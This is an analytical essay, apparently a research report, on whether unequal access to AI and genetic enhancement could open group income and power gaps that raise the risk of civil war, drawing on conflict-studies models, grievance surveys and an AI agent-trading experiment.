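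The American Society for Reproductive Medicine calls for more varied data, which would narrow the gap. The US government's All of Us programme released about 245,000 genomes in 2024, 46 per cent of them from members of racial and ethnic minorities. Biobanks in Japan, Taiwan and China also have large collections. But these projects were set up to study health, and few of their participants have taken a good cognitive test. Statistical methods have also improved. Some give extra weight to variants likely to have a biological effect, because these should work in any population, while variants that are only markers may not. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says that companies still differ considerably in how well their scores work across ancestries, though Herasight has an obvious interest in making that claim.

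The accuracy gap follows continental ancestry, but the groups that fight civil wars often have ancestors from the same continent. Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks are genetically very similar, so a score would work about equally well for all of them. In most African and Asian countries with recent wars, it would work badly for nearly everyone. The gap would divide people mainly in countries such as the United States, Brazil and South Africa, where large groups have ancestors from different continents. Elsewhere, any group difference would have to come from price.

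The effect on incomes would be small even in an extreme case. If every family in one group selected from ten embryos for a generation, and nobody else did, their children's scores would rise by about 1.1 standard deviations. Among British siblings, a score one standard deviation higher goes with a family income about 0.10 standard deviations higher, so the group's income would rise by very roughly 10 per cent. In the main model from Cederman and colleagues' 2011 study, a group with income 10 per cent above the national average has about 2 per cent higher odds of rebelling than a group at the average. In their alternative model, in which small gaps add more risk, the odds are about 12 per cent higher.

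### Implants and drugs

Brain implants don't yet give a healthy person any advantage over someone with a phone. In 2023, two California research teams reported that implants let women who had lost their speech to paralysis produce 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. A healthy person can also control a computer faster by hand or voice. For them, an implant would have to improve memory or reasoning directly to be worth the risk of brain surgery.

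Drugs are easier to get and slightly more effective. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate improved performance by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1, while amphetamine had no clear effect. These small gains on laboratory tests may not carry over to harder work. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers a puzzle that involved choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On the drugs, people tried harder and made more moves, but their moves were worse, and performance tended to fall most among those who had done best on a placebo.

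No study seems to have directly compared people on modafinil with people using a chatbot. But no drug comes close to saving as much time as an early, weak version of ChatGPT did for the professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment. The drugs also wear off within a day and cost little, so they are unlikely to create a lasting division between groups.

### The fear of a hereditary class

Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, described a much stronger technology in *Remaking Eden* (1997). He imagined a United States in 2350 where a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry added genes and run the economy, and the "Naturals" work for them. This division arises from parents buying the best start they can afford for their children, without any government plan. The two classes stop marrying each other and eventually become separate species.

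The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a nature all humans share. Rich and poor both have to enter the genetic lottery, unfair as it may be. If the rich could pay for genetic enhancement to avoid it, he expected "a full-scale class war".

In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan disputes this picture by comparing enhancement with literacy and vaccination, which are worth more to each person when others have them too. Governments paid to spread both partly because they wanted productive populations, and they might do the same for a safe enhancement. Buchanan also rejects Fukuyama's worry about rights, arguing that anyone who can reason about how to treat others is a person with full moral status, however clever others become. He admits that enhanced people might not respect that status.

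In a 2009 paper on cognitive enhancement, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford, argued that greater intelligence can benefit people who were never enhanced, for example when a clever person finds a cure. Height, by contrast, is an advantage largely because other people are shorter, so few would gain if everyone grew. Bostrom and Sandberg accepted that enhancement could increase inequality, and thought the outcome would depend on prices, how quickly enhancement spread, and public policy.

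Their argument works well for medical research but less well for some of the goods people fight over, such as cabinet seats, army commands and university places, which are limited in number. If enhanced Blues win more of them, Greens get fewer, even if Greens also benefit from cures the Blues discover. This is a serious gap in the argument because political exclusion is among the better predictors of civil war.

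### What children would inherit

Silver's hereditary class would form only if selected people had children mainly with one another. Someone with a genetic advantage of 7.2 points from selection who has children with an unselected person passes on half of it, on average. Their children would have an advantage of 3.6 points, and their grandchildren 1.8 if the pattern continued. If selected people have children only with one another, the average advantage stays at 7.2. If each generation also selects embryos, the advantage could approach 14 points in the second generation and 21 in the third, although the gains would probably shrink as families used up the variation between their embryos.

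A lasting upper class would form only if families married within the class and kept paying for selection over several generations. One round of selection would not create one, because a randomly chosen selected child would outscore a randomly chosen unselected child only about 63 per cent of the time.

Fukuyama's class war would also differ from the conflicts in the civil war data. If rich parents in every ethnic group bought the technology, individual inequality would rise, but group inequality might hardly change. Inheritance could slowly turn individual inequality into group inequality. This would happen faster if a group whose members already marry mostly each other, such as some castes in India, could afford to start early, because the advantage would stay within the group.

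AI access has no biological inheritance, though money does pass from parents to children, and money buys AI.

### How fast it could spread

Buchanan, Bostrom and Sandberg's claims about speed are weaker, at least for embryo selection. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and 48 years later only about 2 per cent of American babies are conceived this way. If the parents of all these babies had selected for IQ from ten embryos, the average IQ of American newborns would rise by about 0.14 points. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, expects use to grow because parents want children with desirable traits, but egg retrieval is still unpleasant, and most couples can conceive without IVF.

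When the technology spreads slowly, it remains limited to a rich minority for longer, as Silver feared, but that minority stays too small to shift the average of a whole ethnic group.

Falling prices also help less with embryo selection than with phones or chatbots, which a forty-year-old can start using once they get cheap. Embryo selection reaches only children not yet conceived. If Greens got it ten years after Blues, the Green children conceived in those ten years would go without it for life, and they would be in the workforce for half a century.

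The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Yesterday's Child" (2019) that if the technology keeps improving, each year's enhanced children will soon be out of date. In his post, Gusev put the accuracy of existing scores at about 5 per cent of the variation in IQ, which would give less than 4 points from ten embryos, and companies now sell roughly twice that. Children in a group that adopts selection first could therefore be overtaken by children in a group that waited. This makes a permanent lead less likely than Silver supposed, unless the same families buy the newest version in every generation.

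Two developments could change the pace. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports interest in making eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells, which would give parents many more embryos. Even a hundred embryos would raise the gain only from about 7 points to 12, because each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Breeding several generations of embryos in the laboratory, which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discussed in 2014, would raise it more, but nobody has done this in humans.

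A child born from an embryo selected in 2026 will start work in the late 2040s and earn most in the 2060s or later. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than four years later more than a billion people were using conversational AI every week. A gap in AI access could therefore open, and perhaps close again, several times before embryo selection has any measurable effect on a group's income. Nobody knows, either, what seven extra IQ points will be worth in a labour market after forty years of AI.

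## Would people notice the gap and respond to it as a group?

People who fall behind may not notice, or may not think of themselves as a group. Either would keep an AI gap from becoming a grievance. Most researchers who study civil war can't say how often this happens, because they measure differences in incomes or cabinet posts and assume that people notice them.

It is doubtful that people always see the gaps between groups accurately. *Seeing is not believing* (2013), a study of 19 African countries, compares people's views of the economic gaps between groups with more objective measures and finds that the two can differ substantially. The usual estimates of how such gaps affect conflict therefore combine places where people see the gap with places where they don't. These estimates could understate the danger of a gap that everyone can see and overstate the danger of one that nobody sees.

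### Being poor and being wronged

*Group-Based Injustice, but Not Group-Based Economic Inequality, Predicts Political Violence* (Sakstrup and Bartusevičius, 2024) uses surveys of more than 37,000 people in 18 African countries to separate the belief that your group is poorer than others from the belief that it is treated unfairly. The two beliefs often go together, so the paper tests how well each one predicts people's attitudes to political violence, their willingness to take part in it, and whether they say they have done so.

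The belief in unfair treatment predicted all three. People who believed their group was poorer were less likely to have taken part, and that belief didn't predict the other two. Sakstrup and Bartusevičius suggest that lower economic status rarely makes people angry by itself, and that people who think their group is poor also tend to doubt that they can change anything through politics. Some people who had already fought may have described their group as wronged to justify themselves, but that wouldn't explain why those who thought their group was poorer were less likely to have taken part.

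Southern Tanzania shows how long people can live with a gap they know about. The regions of Mtwara and Lindi have been poorer than the rest of the country at least since independence, but they stayed peaceful. From 2010, companies found large gas fields off the coast, and President Jakaya Kikwete, campaigning for election that year, promised that Mtwara would be "the new Dubai". The government then decided to build a 532-kilometre pipeline to take gas to Dar es Salaam. Local people, who had expected the gas to supply industries in their own region, rioted in 2012 and 2013.

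Must and Rustad (2018) surveyed 800 people there in 2015 for *Mtwara will be the New Dubai*. Those who thought the government treated their region unfairly were the most likely to support the unrest and to have joined it. An earlier draft, *What triggers civil unrest support and behaviour?* (2016), reports that people who thought the region was poorer were more likely to support unrest but no more likely to have taken part. Feeling poorer than other individuals made no difference to either. The survey came two years after the riots, so it can't show that the sense of injustice came first. Must and Rustad rely for that on 35 interviews, in which people gave much the same account of neglect, hope and a broken promise.

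Evidence from places with more serious violence is broadly similar. Hillesund (2015), in *A dangerous discrepancy*, found that Palestinians who rated their civil and political rights higher were less likely to prefer violent to nonviolent resistance. But personal grievances matter as well as collective ones. In a poll in the Niger Delta, described in *Which Grievances Make People Support Violence against the State?*, people were more likely to support violence if they thought the country shared its oil revenue unfairly, and also if oil production had destroyed their own livelihood.

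Whether a gap seems unjust may depend on who provides what is missing. Selway describes a 2014 study of Indonesia in which violence between communities was more common where groups had unequal water sources, but less common where they differed in malnutrition or floor quality. The researchers reasoned that water comes from the government, the community or a charity, so a bad supply is a public sign of unequal treatment, while a family's floor depends on its own income. They tested many measures, so some of these results could be due to chance. If their explanation is right, though, unequal access to AI tutors in state schools is more likely to seem unjust than unequal access to chatbot subscriptions, which families buy for themselves.

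### A market with unequal agents

A bad AI agent is harder to notice than a dry well. The best evidence for this is a small experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and let AI agents trade their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what price. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

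Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know about this difference. One of the all-Opus runs was the real market. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people exchanged the goods afterwards.

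The comparison between strong and weak agents comes from the mixed runs, although the price estimates also use data from the other two.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Chance of a difference this large if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 6% |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 3% |
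| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 points higher | 38% |

The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people around 12 or 13 per cent on a typical trade. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People couldn't make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain hard, which had no significant effect on prices or sales.

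The people represented by Haiku didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. They also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher.

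The rankings are weaker evidence than the fairness ratings. With only 28 participants, about 20 would have had to prefer Opus for a statistically significant result, so the test could easily have missed a real preference. On the other hand, participants could compare all four results side by side, while a customer in a real market sees only one.

The market was also friendly. Colleagues were trading old belongings using the company's money, and some asked their agents to be nice. People might examine a deal much more closely if it set their rent or wages.

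### Losses that nobody sees

People can't resent a loss they don't notice. Anthropic had to run the same market several times with different models to find the gap, and a Green tenant can't do that.

People may also compare themselves mainly with those who live nearby. In research on Xinjiang that Selway reviews, Uyghurs took part in violence only where their own county was unequal. If that is typical, Greens would care less about what agents do for Blues in a distant capital.

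Even the direct effect might be modest. Worse bargaining alone would probably cost a group far less than 13 per cent of its entire income, and even a 13 per cent loss would create a smaller gap than the 20 per cent one that raises the odds of war by about 6 per cent in Cederman and colleagues' main model.

But losses that nobody notices still make people poorer. After some years, Greens might see that they were falling behind, and someone could then find out why. A company with records of millions of negotiations could easily compare the prices paid in Green and Blue districts. If those figures leaked, Greens who had each made a few bad deals would learn that the same thing had happened across their group. They would also learn that the company could have known for years, which might make them angrier than the lost money did.

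Tanzania supports this only in part. After the government broke its promise, the rioters added decades of neglect to their complaints. But people in Mtwara had always known that their region was poor, so the case shows how quickly a familiar gap can come to seem unjust. Nobody seems to have directly studied what happens when people discover a hidden gap. The closest AI parallel to the pipeline would be a data centre that used a poor region's electricity while the benefits went to the capital, after politicians had promised local jobs.

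People can also blame AI for losses it didn't cause. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that whether AI really caused layoffs matters less than whom the public holds responsible for them. The difficulty of seeing an AI gap therefore protects a country only against accurate grievances, since a politician could accuse the Blues of cheating with better AI without any evidence.

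Having weaker AI agents than other people will probably cause little anger by itself for some time. Public decisions about who gets AI are easier to see and to call unjust.

### Favouritism from a label

Noticing the gap would not by itself make "people without AI" a group, but psychologists have found that it takes very little to make people favour their own side. In 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues published experiments with schoolboys aged 14 and 15 in Bristol. In one, each boy said which abstract paintings he preferred, without knowing which were by Klee and which by Kandinsky. The researchers then told him privately which painter's group he was in, though they had assigned the groups at random. He divided small sums of money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and could not give any to himself.

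Most boys gave more money to members of their own group. They often accepted less for their own group if that put it further ahead of the other one. They had no history with these groups, had not met as a group, and gained nothing personally. If a supposed shared taste in paintings can produce this favoritism, using the same AI model might too.

Later experiments found limits to this favouritism. In 1992, Amélie Mummendey and colleagues asked people to share out unpleasant noise instead of money, and the bias mostly disappeared. People who reward their own side a little more don't necessarily want to hurt the other. In 1993, David Karp and colleagues found that the favouritism also disappeared when participants knew their own payment was fixed, which suggests people are generous to their group partly because they expect generosity in return.

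This kind of exchange could happen among users of AI assistants. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues suggested that users may come to favour one another. One practical reason is that two assistants could agree on a lease in seconds, while a person without one would need several phone calls. A landlord might therefore prefer tenants with assistants without feeling any loyalty to them. This is still conjecture, and although it would put other tenants at a disadvantage, the disadvantage would end for any tenant who got an assistant.

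### What a rebel leader needs

It takes much more to hold an armed group together. Østby (2013), in *Inequality and political violence*, considers group identity critical for recruiting fighters and keeping their allegiance. Gubler, Selway and Varshney (2016), in *Crosscutting cleavages and ethno-communal violence*, contrast rebels, who leave their ordinary lives behind, with rioters, who take part briefly and then return to theirs.

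A rebel leader therefore has to persuade people that the cause is theirs, which is easier when they see signs of their group's disadvantage every day. The leader also has to find recruits, pass on messages, hide from the government and pressure those who refuse to join. All of this is easier if the group lives together in one region, where neighbours know who is helping and can shun those who aren't. Gubler and colleagues also cite Monica Duffy Toft's argument that a group already living on the land it wants is more confident that it can win that land and has a right to it.

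People without AI have almost none of these advantages. They don't share a language or a homeland, and few of them know one another as people without AI. A leader would have to get them to see themselves as a group before recruiting them.

Most countries already have divisions that a leader could use, and how much those divisions overlap seems to matter a great deal. Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to begin where class, region and religion all cut across ethnicity. In Sri Lanka, religion reinforces ethnicity, because most Sinhalese are Buddhist and most Tamils are Hindu. India's Muslims usually speak the same regional language as the Hindus around them, so language there cuts across religion. Demands for secession in India have been strong where ethnicity, religion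 and region coincide, as in Nagaland and Mizoram.

The twelvefold difference is for three divisions together, so one new technology would not change the risk twelvefold. It also comes from comparing countries, and those with well-mixed populations may be peaceful partly for other reasons. A long peace may also have allowed people to mix.

### Loyalists and opponents of AI

Jedlička imagines new groups forming around AI itself. He criticises scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control to AI systems with little resistance. He thinks societies are more likely to split, and describes two possible blocs. The "AI-loyalists" would be people who depend on the industry for a living, such as staff of AI companies and their service firms, together with the owners. Their opponents, the "anti-AI radicals" or "anti-AI anarchists", would be people who had lost work or control over their lives because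 of AI.

If governments did not help the losers, for example by redistributing income or protecting some jobs, each bloc might come to define itself by its opposition to the other. Jedlička adds a psychological reason for the split, which is that some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resist AI systems because they feel that these restrict their freedom. He thinks this could lead to organised and possibly violent conflict, but he also allows for peaceful outcomes.

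Jedlička's precedents include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI, attempts to sabotage training data, and the screenwriters' contract fight of 2023. The paper has no data, and he says the historical analogies are only illustrations. None of these movements turned into a civil war. The Luddites came from tight-knit trades in a few districts. This gave them more of what a rebel leader needs than most opponents of AI have, but the army still contained them.

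These blocs also don't match the division between people with and without access. Jedlička's radicals want less AI, so a free subscription wouldn't satisfy them. Many people would also fit partly in each bloc, like a translator who has lost clients to AI and uses a chatbot to look for other work. Jedlička points out that displaced workers are now often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. But they are more likely to organise a strike or a political party than an insurgency.

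### Could the enhanced become a people?

The Ethnic Power Relations data cover groups whose members believe they share ancestry and culture, so AI users would not appear in them however much political power they had. If AI users formed a named organisation and fought the state, UCDP would record the conflict, because its definition doesn't require the rebels to be an ethnic group.

People with genetic enhancements would be closer to an ethnic group, because no one could acquire the trait later in life and parents could pass it on to their children. Gubler and colleagues note that class can become much like ethnicity when people stay for life in the class they were born into. Their examples are American slavery, South African apartheid and the Indian caste system.

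Those systems relied on boundaries that everyone could recognise, and in the United States and South Africa the law enforced them. A child from a selected embryo looks like any other child and may never learn about the selection. The few families who have used the technology have no common language or territory. A few extra IQ points probably wouldn't make enhanced people a distinct group unless others began to treat them as one, for example if a government reserved certain jobs for people with high genetic scores or banned enhanced people from holding office.

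### The same gap along different lines

Suppose 30 per cent of a country's people have only poor AI. In one version, nearly all of them are Greens in the northern provinces, because the models handle their language badly and the government has bought tools only in the Blues' language. The Greens already have a shared identity, with parties, newspapers and a homeland, and perhaps older complaints to which they can add this one. Those who also speak the Blues' language can avoid much of the practical harm, but they may still feel insulted by the government's choice.

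In another version, the people with poor AI are mostly over 65 and come from both groups. Many have children or grandchildren who can use an AI system for them. They live all over the country, and old Greens and old Blues have the same complaint, which gives them a reason to vote together. The total loss could be as large as in the first version, but it would be very hard to organize a rebellion around it.

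People can organise more easily by occupation than by age, because colleagues know one another and may have a union. But they are more likely to strike than to rebel, because the members of one occupation are usually too few and too scattered to fight a state, and some can find other work.

Class is more worrying, because poor people have sometimes fought civil wars as a class. According to Selway's summary of Siroky and Hechter's *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, ethnic conflict dominates over class conflict where the gaps between groups are large and the gaps within them are small. An AI gap between rich and poor in every group would therefore push towards class conflict. But a movement of poor people lacks rich members who could pay for a rebellion, and it has to unite Greens and Blues who may not trust each other. Nepal's Maoists fought in the name of class, but they drew many of their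 recruits from Indigenous groups with their own grievances.

A gap that cuts across ethnic lines could still lead to violence. Gubler and colleagues argue that cross-cutting divisions can make riots more likely even though they make civil war less likely. When a minority becomes as prosperous as the majority, members of the majority in every class may feel threatened, and both groups compete for the same good jobs. In the Indonesian city of Poso, Christians had long dominated government employment, but by the 1990s Muslims had become the majority there and had won many of those jobs. Then the Asian financial crisis pushed unemployment as high as 50 per cent. Large riots between the two groups began in 1998.

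Gubler and colleagues tested the idea on 246 Indonesian districts from 1997 to 2014 and called their quantitative evidence mixed. The danger seemed greatest in cities, where members of the two groups live close together but often don't know each other. If Gubler and colleagues are right, a free AI tutor that helped a poor minority catch up could make civil war less likely but riots more likely, at least while the majority adjusted to the competition.

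## Under what conditions could an AI gap lead to civil war?

An AI gap would be most likely to lead to civil war in a poor country with a weak government, if it made an already disadvantaged ethnic group fall further behind. A gap of the same size would add much less risk in a rich country or between groups that started out equal. Both conclusions come from wars that had nothing to do with AI, so the calculations below only illustrate how past patterns might combine.

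### The same boom in two invented countries

In the first country, everyone earns 100. Blues are 80 per cent of the population and Greens are 20 per cent. AI then raises Blue incomes by half, to 150, and the Greens gain nothing. The national average rises to 140, so each Green now earns 71 per cent of the average.

In Cederman and colleagues' main 2011 model, this gives the Greens an inequality score of 0.113 and raises their odds of involvement in the start of a civil war by about 22 per cent.

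The second country is the same except that the Greens start at 60. Their income is 65 per cent of the average before the boom and 45 per cent after it. Their score rises from 0.183 to 0.622, and their odds rise about 2.1-fold. Given only the uncertainty in the model's estimate for inequality, the increase could be anywhere from 1.7-fold to 2.7-fold.

The boom also makes both countries richer on average, and richer countries have fewer civil wars. The same model has a coefficient of −0.8639 for the logarithm of national income. Average income rises by 40 per cent in the first country and 43 per cent in the second, which multiplies the odds of rebellion by about 0.75 and 0.73. The net odds ratios are about 0.91 and 1.57. In the equal country, the Greens become slightly less likely to rebel, even though they gained nothing. In the unequal one, a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of rebellion would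 rise to about 0.8 per cent.

In this model, if a group earning less than about 78 per cent of the average income gains nothing while others get richer, its odds of rebelling rise from the start. If the group earns more than that, its odds fall at first, then rise once the gap is wide enough. In the equal country, Blue incomes would have to grow by about 80 per cent before the Greens' odds of rebelling returned to their original level.

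Other models in the same study give different sizes for these effects:

| Model | Equal start, gap only | Equal start, gap and growth | Greens start behind, gap only | Greens start behind, gap and growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1.22 | 0.91 | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| Including small groups | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.14 |
| Risk rises with the plain income ratio | 1.57 | 1.16 | 2.12 | 1.54 |

The last row, which assumes that the Greens in the equal country start just below the average, shows that growth doesn't reliably cancel out a new gap. In all three models, the danger is still greater where AI widens an old gap than where it creates a new one. The difference is largest in the main model, partly because that model squares the gap.

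### Why a real boom might not follow the formula

The income coefficient mostly reflects differences between countries such as Norway and Nepal. Norway is richer, but it also has courts, roads and police that took generations to build. A country whose income rose by 40 per cent in ten years wouldn't gain all of these in that time.

The risk in the example also depends on why higher national income makes civil war less likely. One explanation is that people with decent jobs are harder to recruit. If so, growth wouldn't restrain the Greens, who are no better off, and the relevant odds ratios would be closer to 1.22 and 2.1. Another explanation is that richer states can afford better police and services. In that case, Blue prosperity could lower the risk of a Green rebellion, provided the government can tax it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho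 expects governments outside the United States to struggle to do so, because American AI companies could shift their profits to tax havens.

The formula also holds political exclusion constant. If the Greens lost their only cabinet seats because of the AI boom, their odds would be multiplied by another 3.2 in the main model, which is more than the effect of the income gap in either country. Cross-country comparisons can't show whether the boom would cause that loss, or how people would react to a gap that opened within a decade.

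### A poor country with a language gap

In a hypothetical country with an income of $1,500 per person, the Blues run the ministries and the Greens live in the north. AI models work well in the Blues' language but badly in the Greens'. The government still moves land claims, exam preparation and farm advice onto AI systems.

Access here is unequal along group lines, and the Greens can see who made the decision. They have a homeland where they can organise, and the state may be too weak to stop them. Of the four scenarios, this one is the most like past ethnic wars.

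The income gap is the least plausible part of this scenario. Most people in such a country farm or trade on a small scale, and it's hard to see how AI would soon raise Blue incomes by half. Better farming advice might increase a harvest by a few per cent, but a gap of that size would hardly change the odds of civil war.

AI could change who holds power before it visibly changes incomes. If civil service exams favour people who have practised with a good AI tutor, a group with less access to such tutors could lose government posts for years before economists noticed any income gap. Mistakes in an automated land registry could be worse, because a family that loses its farm knows at once.

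The gap would also have to last. In Kosovo, 17 years passed between the mass protests of 1981 and the war, although in Nepal the war began within months of the police campaign. In the meantime, developers might fix the language problem, or the government might hire translators. The United Nations panel found that gaps between languages were not narrowing in 2026, which is a reason not to rely on developers to fix the problem.

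### A rich country divided by class or occupation

In a rich country, the main gap might be between people who own or direct AI systems and people whose work those systems take over. This gap could be much larger than the language gap, and easy to see. But the accountants and translators who lost their jobs would include both Blues and Greens, so the losses wouldn't match the existing division between groups.

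Higher national income also makes civil war much less likely. If the main model's estimate holds at high incomes, the odds of civil war for a group in a country with $45,000 per person are about one-nineteenth of those for a similar group in the country with $1,500. The data include too few wars in rich countries to make the exact figure reliable, but that rarity is itself a reason to expect few wars there.

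Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025) argues that AI could overcome this brake. Its author, Timothy Heath of the research organisation RAND, builds on work by Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin, who study why states break down. They look for two conditions: stagnant or falling living standards for most people, and "elite overproduction", which means that far more people expect an elite career than there are positions for them.

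Heath thinks the United States already has both problems, and that AI that can do the work of lawyers, analysts and programmers would make the second much worse. Popular movements usually lack money and organisation. Displaced professionals could supply both, and some of them have contacts in the army and the government. If the state tried to suppress a revolt they led, it could set off a civil war. Heath thinks democracies are especially vulnerable because they are less willing than autocracies to purge or imprison surplus elites.

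This is a good answer to the objection that poor people can't pay for a rebellion. It also explains why losing a million professional jobs might be more dangerous than losing a million factory jobs.

The historical evidence is harder to judge. According to Heath, about 75 per cent of past societies in this predicament suffered some kind of political collapse, such as civil war or revolution. That figure depends on which societies count, and researchers will find frustrated elites more easily when they already know a revolution followed. The figure also combines civil wars with other kinds of collapse, and the societies were poorer than the United States is now.

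More recently, mass youth unemployment did not bring Greece or Spain close to civil war. In 2013, more than half of the young people in the labour force in both countries were out of work, many of them graduates. They held huge demonstrations, emigrated, and voted for new or formerly marginal parties, one of which governed Greece from 2015. AI might provoke more anger, because it would take careers away from people who already had them, along with mortgages to pay and useful contacts. But those people could also vote, and many would have savings and homes to lose in a war.

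The argument is more convincing when the displaced professionals belong to a group with other grievances. In the early 1970s, Sri Lanka began requiring Tamil students to score higher than Sinhalese students for admission to the same university courses. Resentment of this policy helped militant groups recruit educated young Tamils. Green professionals could be in a similar position if AI took their jobs while a Blue government protected the jobs of Blue professionals.

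### A region that wants to keep its AI income

Suppose a fifth of a country's population lives in a region where people earn 150, while people elsewhere earn 100. AI then doubles incomes in the region to 300. In the main model, this doubling multiplies the region's odds of rebelling by about 2.3, or 1.9 after allowing for national growth. This estimate is less reliable than the one for poor groups because few rich groups have rebelled.

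For a region enriched by AI to fight for independence, it needs a shared identity as well as money. Many people in the San Francisco area have grown rich from AI, but they aren't an ethnic group with a history of wanting independence. Catalonia does have such a history, and its income per head is roughly a fifth above the Spanish average. In 2017 its government held an independence referendum that Spanish courts had banned, then declared independence. Police beat some of the voters, and Madrid removed the Catalan government and prosecuted its leaders. No war followed, even though Catalonia had wealth, a shared identity and a long-standing complaint about subsidising the rest of Spain.

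Secession might be less attractive to a region with AI income than to one with oil income. Oil stays in the ground, but an AI company can move its staff and rent computers in another country, so a region that fought for its AI income could lose it.

On the other hand, the central government might fight harder to keep the region. Carvalho expects governments to draw the leading AI companies into their security services, to guard against theft and gain an advantage over rivals. A government that depended on those companies for its defence could hardly let them leave with a seceding region. It might also worry that other groups would follow. Cederman and colleagues cite Barbara Walter's argument that governments with many restive groups refuse concessions to any one of them, as Moscow did with the Chechens. Such refusals may deter most groups. In their main model, each additional excluded group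 in a country lowers the odds of conflict for any one of them by about 5 per cent. But a group that isn't deterred then faces a government with a strong reason not to compromise.

Secession would be more dangerous if the breakaway region had a large minority loyal to the central government, as Croatia had with its Serbs, or if the national army were ready to intervene.

### A hereditary enhanced minority

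The embryo selection that companies now sell is too new and too weak to create an enhanced minority that could fight a civil war. For that to happen, genetic enhancement would have to become much stronger, and one group would have to keep it largely to itself.

A small enhanced group would also be unlikely to rebel. Cederman and colleagues draw on bargaining theory, in which weak groups avoid wars they can't win and strong ones get concessions without fighting. In their main model, the odds of conflict peak when an excluded group makes up about 38 per cent of the combined population of that group and the groups in power. At 5 per cent, the odds are about half as high, though the estimate is imprecise. Genetic advantages might make a minority stronger than others of its size, but a more intelligent minority would probably have better options than an insurgency.

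An AI gap would be more dangerous if the enhanced minority ruled. In Burundi, the Tutsi, about 15 per cent of the population, controlled the army, and a civil war from 1993 to 2005 killed about 300,000 people by common estimates. If an enhanced minority kept the large majority out of government, the evidence on political exclusion would apply directly.

The majority could also attack first. Mobs have often attacked prosperous minorities, as they did the ethnic Chinese in Indonesia in 1998. Such an attack would be a riot or a massacre unless the minority organised an armed force and fought the state.

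### Better-equipped states and rebels

AI may help governments stop a rebellion before it starts. Carvalho describes research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. China also exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

A government with better information could arrest rebel organisers and leave everyone else alone. This could reduce indiscriminate police violence, which was one cause of past wars and helped Nepal's Maoists to recruit.

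But even an accurate system can produce many indiscriminate arrests. Suppose that 1,000 rebels live among a million Greens, and that software classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It would flag 990 rebels and almost 10,000 innocent people. If the police arrested everyone it flagged, Greens would see about ten wrongful arrests for each correct one. A weak state might also buy the cameras but lack the trained police to act on what they show. The Chinese results come from a strong state dealing with protests, so they may not carry over to an insurgency in remote mountains.

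Rebels can use AI as well. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian insurgent group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. The group uses it in both combat and daily operations. But Boko Haram has been fighting the state since 2009, so in this case AI has strengthened an existing rebellion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, expects AI's effect on extremist groups to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". These groups will probably rely on the same commercial and open-source tools as everyone else.

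AI can write propaganda and plan supply routes, but a rebel army still needs weapons, food and people who are willing to risk their lives. AI could make it easier to find those people, particularly in a scattered group whose members don't know one another.

Unequal access to AI may therefore increase grievance but reduce the opportunity to rebel. Greens with poor AI have more to resent, but their rebels have worse tools than the Blue army. If Greens later get good AI while their older grievances remain, rebellion could become easier, as Weidmann and colleagues' study of internet access suggests.

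### Domination without war

A large enough advantage in AI could prevent a civil war by leaving the weaker side no chance of winning. Carvalho gives the fullest account of how this might happen, and presents it as an unlikely worst case.

His argument starts with European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, who gave up some wealth and power because they feared revolution, and supported schools and health care because industry needed capable workers. AI could remove both reasons, because machines would do the work, surveillance would contain dissent, and endless personalised entertainment would distract people from politics.

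Carvalho illustrates the economic side with a family that owns a car factory. Today the family pays workers to build cars, sells the cars, pays taxes, and buys food and services with what remains. With capable enough robots, it could use the factory to make household robots that grew its food and ran its home. The family would then have no workers to negotiate with and few transactions for the government to tax, and it would lose nothing if everyone else became poor.

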